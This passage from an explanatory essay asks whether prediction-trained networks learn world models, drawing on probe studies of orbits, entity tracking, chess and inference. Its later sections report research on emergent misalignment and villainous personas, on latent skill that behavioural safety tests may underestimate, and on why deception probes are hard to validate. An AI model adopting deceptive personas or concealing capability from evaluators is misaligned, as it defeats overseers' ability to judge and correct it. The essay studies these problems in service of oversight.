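What these transformers encoded depended on their context length. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

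The transformer with the long context also predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. So the training that Sutskever describes, which rewards better prediction, favoured Kepler's model over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's model, which physicists prefer, only by removing most of the network's context.

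This result changes what the orbit experiments show about Sutskever's argument. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on each other and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so the orbits in their main experiment were exact ellipses. A network that represents the ellipse and the planet's progress around it has learned a compact fact about what produced its data. Newton's law is more useful because it also covers falling apples, tides and planets that disturb one another, but none of these was in the training data. Representing forces would help a network more if it were trained on a wider range of motions, although neither study tested this.

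The reply also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and was easier to encode than in the original experiment. They relied on linear probes without intervening on the networks, so their experiments show that the networks contained the ellipse or the force, but do not establish that the networks used it to predict.

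### Models trained on ordinary text

Researchers usually test language models on texts with a simple hidden state that they can check, because nobody can write down the full hidden state behind a newspaper article. In one such test, the model reads a description of objects in boxes and must say what a box contains after several changes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that in 2023, models trained only on text failed this test entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. It also reports that much smaller models can now track people and things in natural stories better than humans do.

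Good answers do not show how a model produced them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside three open models as they took the box test. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, then gave instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

If a model updated an inventory as it read, a probe at the final word should recover the location of every object. In CodeLlama-13B, probes located the mentioned objects correctly less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only once the question made clear which box mattered. The second result is weak evidence of a world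 model by itself, because the model is about to write the contents of that box.

The models also handled removals differently from an inventory. They attached a tag that suppressed the removed object's name as an answer in general, instead of taking the object out of a particular box. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed and confirmed that the models made them. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these mistakes.

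Probes can also make language models look more sophisticated than they are. Researchers have used probes to extract rough maps of the world from models' activations, but Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together also contain a rough linear map of geography. Finding such a map may therefore not show that the model learned it.

The results from toy models therefore apply only in part to language models. Open language models did track belief states in long prompts, but the box experiments found no equivalent of Othello-GPT's complete, constantly updated representation of the board, probably because the training differs. In Othello, the legal moves at every turn depend on discs all over the board, so a network has to work out most of the board each time. In a story, very few next words depend on the contents of all seven boxes, and a transformer can look back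 at the earlier text when one does. A language model reading a detective novel may likewise collect the clues when it has to predict the culprit's name, without having kept track of every suspect throughout.

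## What does the claim imply for capability forecasts and alignment?

A language model that identifies the culprit in a detective novel only when it has to predict the name has still solved the mystery, but the novelist already knew the answer. Forecasts of AI capabilities depend partly on whether a model trained to predict human writing can also work out things that none of the writers knew.

### Can a predictor surpass the people it learned from?

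In a 2023 interview, Patel put to Sutskever the usual objection that a network that learns to predict what people do can only copy them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, but the network could extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

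Answering Sutskever's question takes more than a representation of the people in the data. The network has to combine human characteristics to a degree that no text shows, and the result has to be correct as well as impressive. Next-token training tests neither the combination nor its correctness, because the loss covers only text that someone wrote. Two networks with the same loss could therefore give very different answers, depending on their inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several. In addition, much of the writing about brilliant people is fiction by authors who could not do what their characters do, so a network may mainly have learned how ordinary writers imagine a genius.

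Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, accepts Sutskever's argument and gives a different reason for rejecting a human ceiling. He argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it did. Someone who lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, only had to multiply. A network that predicts the factors from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. The network also has a fixed amount of computation per token to predict passages that people may have spent days on.

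Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to his stronger claim that the training task is harder than being a human. People don't do human tasks perfectly either, so the comparison depends on how well each task has to be done. Even critics accepted that the loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, but a network may be unable to learn everything the loss rewards. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers, and the path puzzle showed that transformers can fail to learn much simpler skills that would lower their loss.

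### Chess players and fictional facts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of a predictor that surpassed its sources. They trained transformers to predict the text of online chess games between players rated below a chosen limit. The networks saw the moves and results, but not the ratings or rules. Two networks, one trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the other on players rated up to 1,300, both reached a rating of about 1,500.

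A perfect predictor that chose moves at random according to its own probabilities would play like an average of the players it predicts, so it couldn't beat the best of them. The improvement came from lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable choice. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A program that always plays the most probable move will find the best move every time. But if all the players make the same mistake 60% of the time, the program will make that mistake every time.

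The method therefore needs players who make different mistakes. A third network, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't describe the difference between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. They also point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, as Sutskever's imaginary person would have to do.

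In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues looked for other ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained language models on facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. Averaging out errors worked here too. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

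A model can also benefit if experts write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, let r_a(x) be a's average score on question x, and let g(a|x) be the share of the text about x that a wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can beat both experts only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the experts must tend to write more about the questions they answer better. When they did, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

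The hardest test was closest to Sutskever's argument. Each question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but it combined them correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which names occur together. When it could write out the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. These experiments show that a predictor can combine what different people know. They don't cover what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, and none required the model to produce the work of someone more capable than the experts.

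### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, 2026) tested whether models infer facts that their training data imply but never state. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. The researchers never told the models this rule. They removed 5% of the transitions from the training data, choosing only ones that could be inferred from the rule and the remaining transitions.

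The researchers trained models on paths of two actions in two ways. In next-state training, a model saw the starting state, the first action, the resulting state and the second action, and had to predict the final state. Models trained this way learned every transition in the training data but stayed at chance on transitions missing from it, even with larger models, more states or longer training. Compositional training used the same paths but hid the intermediate state from the input. Models then got 96% of the missing transitions right on average for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and actions that equal two others in sequence.

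This is probably because a model given the intermediate state can look up each step as a separate fact. When the state is hidden, the model has to learn how actions combine.

Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on family relations and successions among renamed people. One version of the text included "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other included "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The test was to complete the sentence "Dana's grandparent is Vera", which appeared in neither version.

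| Missing facts | Intermediate step shown | Intermediate step hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial worlds, three kinds of rule | Chance | 96% |
| Artificial worlds, actions that return to the start after several repeats | Chance | Chance |
| Language models, grandparents | About 1% | 73% |
| Language models, successors and predecessors | About 1% | 45% |
| Language models, parents and children | Failed | Failed |

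These results count against inferring that a model understands the whole because it predicts the parts well. The language models used next-token prediction with both phrasings, so the results don't show that it is the obstacle. The phrasing determined whether the model could succeed without combining facts. Ordinary writers leave out many intermediate steps, so models may learn more from web text than from next-state training, although these experiments don't measure how much more.

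The 73% also overstates what the models inferred. If a model had read that Vera is Dana's parent's parent, it only needed to learn that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When the researchers removed such shortcuts from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.

Longer chains of inference were harder still. In worlds where the order of actions doesn't matter, a transformer trained on hidden two-action paths recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from its data. It recovered 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first, and 15% of those that were one inference further away. Training on four-action paths raised the second figure from 49% to 95%. Extrapolating to a more capable person would presumably require such long chains, so the decline matters more for Sutskever's forecast than the average of 96%.

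### Sutskever's view in 2025

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded the company SSI, told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practises for 100 hours.

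Sutskever kept his earlier view of pretraining data, telling Patel that they are "like the whole world as projected by people onto text". He added that it is hard to tell how a model relies on these data, and that it might make mistakes where they happen to give too little support. Such a model could still represent people well wherever its training data include a lot about them.

The interview therefore limits the 2023 claim more than it retracts it. Extrapolating to a person who doesn't exist depends on generalisation, the ability Sutskever now finds weakest in models. His original claim was already conditional on a good enough network, and in the same 2023 interview he said the approach of the time was probably "not quite" the one that would lead to artificial general intelligence. But by 2025 his expectations for existing methods had clearly fallen, and he predicted that they would go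 some distance and then "peter out".

### Why the proofs of 2026 do not settle it

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that AI as a whole cannot surpass humans is untenable. It is harder to say whether prediction alone could have surpassed them, because developers also train their leading models by reinforcement learning after pretraining. Sutskever told Patel that in this stage the model works on a problem for thousands of steps or more, a grader scores the solution, and training uses the score to adjust every step. Citing posts on Twitter, he said companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

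Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof that no mathematician would have written. It also starts from the pretrained network, which may supply many of the ideas. To find out how much prediction contributed to a proof, researchers would have to test the same network before reinforcement learning, allowing as many attempts and checking answers the same way. Without that comparison, the proofs fit both Sutskever's 2023 forecast and the view that prediction supplied only a starting point. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already called the limits of pure prediction an academic question, because developers now use so much other training as well.

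### Knowing what people value

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. If a network learns about people's hopes and motives to predict what they write, it should also learn a lot about what they value. Developers would then only have to get the network to act on what it already represents, instead of writing out human values in full.

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described two stages of training. He said that after pretraining, the model in effect predicts how a random piece of internet text would continue. It has learned about the world, but its training has not specified how it should behave. In the second stage, developers communicate "what it is that we want it to be" rather than teach it new knowledge.

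But this communication can fail however much the network has learned. A con artist, for example, understands what victims value and uses it against them. In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the abilities to learn human values and to optimise for them are both fragile, and he asked whether both were cases of unreliable generalisation. If so, a model could learn the right behaviour in training and fail to extend it to new situations, even if its training data included extensive writing about human values.

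Some evidence suggests that good behaviour extends beyond the topics a model is trained on. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it on safe answers about only harassment and illegal activity. It then behaved more safely in general, including in areas filtered out of the data. A model fine-tuned on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, also came to agree more with consequentialist beliefs than with rule-based ones. Developers may thus pass on more of a moral outlook than they intended.

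### Honest and dishonest characters

A network that predicts text well has to predict text by both liars and honest writers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why in terms of a persona, the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. A network that infers a speaker's persona can better predict the rest of that speaker's text, so the persona is part of the hidden state of the source.

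*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters it simulates to things that move according to those laws. The network need not share its characters' goals, just as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the people they govern. The essay calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to its own. A harmless network could therefore produce a harmful character if such a character fit the text.

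*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Training on those examples could be selecting a villainous character.

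In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features directly made up to 62% of a previously well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models nearly restored normal behaviour. The researchers traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

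In their last experiment, fine-tuning on those web documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The structure or machine-written phrasing of the examples must therefore matter as well as the villains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms that keep characters distinct, so the model doesn't simply switch from one coherent character to another.

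The persona account may also become less accurate as training methods change. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but it is unsure whether later training gives a model goals of its own beyond those of its characters, or whether longer and more intensive training will make models less like characters.

Yudkowsky writes that a network has to know which mistakes a person will make in order to predict them, and that an actress playing a character who makes those mistakes is not necessarily as error-prone as the character. He concludes that networks trained on text are predictors and not simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought as people do. As a commenter noted, this conclusion goes beyond his argument, since a prediction task doesn't determine what kind of system will perform it.

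In chess, at least, there is evidence that a network imitating a weak player can retain the information it needs to play better. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. It used positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder for a weak player but the best move for a strong one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions.

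The retraining used the best moves as its targets, so the 82.8% measures what the final layer can learn to extract, which is more than the network was using before. But most of the gain remained when the researchers trained that layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to activations from lower ratings. The activations for weak players must have contained much of what stronger play required. If the same is true of language models, safety tests that judge a model by its behaviour could underestimate what it can do.

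### Reading the network for oversight

Overseers might avoid that problem by examining a network's internal representations. If a network represents a speaker's intentions because doing so helps it predict text, a probe might reveal when it is simulating someone who intends to deceive. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that people's understanding of models was "still quite rudimentary", but he expected that a small, well-understood network would eventually study a large one that people don't understand. He wanted developers to combine this with behavioural tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

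However, probes require examples with known answers. Researchers could check their readings of Othello-GPT against every square of the board, and Jiao and colleagues could calculate from the position whether each of their 172 concepts was present. They chose chess partly because knowledge and skill are hard to define and measure in natural language. An overseer who wants a probe for deception needs correctly labeled examples, but people can't label the lies they fail to notice, which are the most worrying ones.

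If developers train a probe on statements that experts have labelled true or false, the probe might learn to detect either what is true or what experts believe. These two kinds of probe would give the same readings on every statement the experts labelled correctly, but different readings on questions that the experts get wrong. Developers therefore cannot tell from high accuracy on the labelled examples which kind they have.

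An intervention can show that the model uses what the probe reads, but not whether the probe reads the truth or expert opinion. The intervention could succeed in either case, because much of the model's training text reports expert opinion, which would therefore also affect what it writes. A better test would use questions that experts once got wrong and have since answered, with a model trained only on text from before the correction. It would still cover only mistakes that people eventually found.
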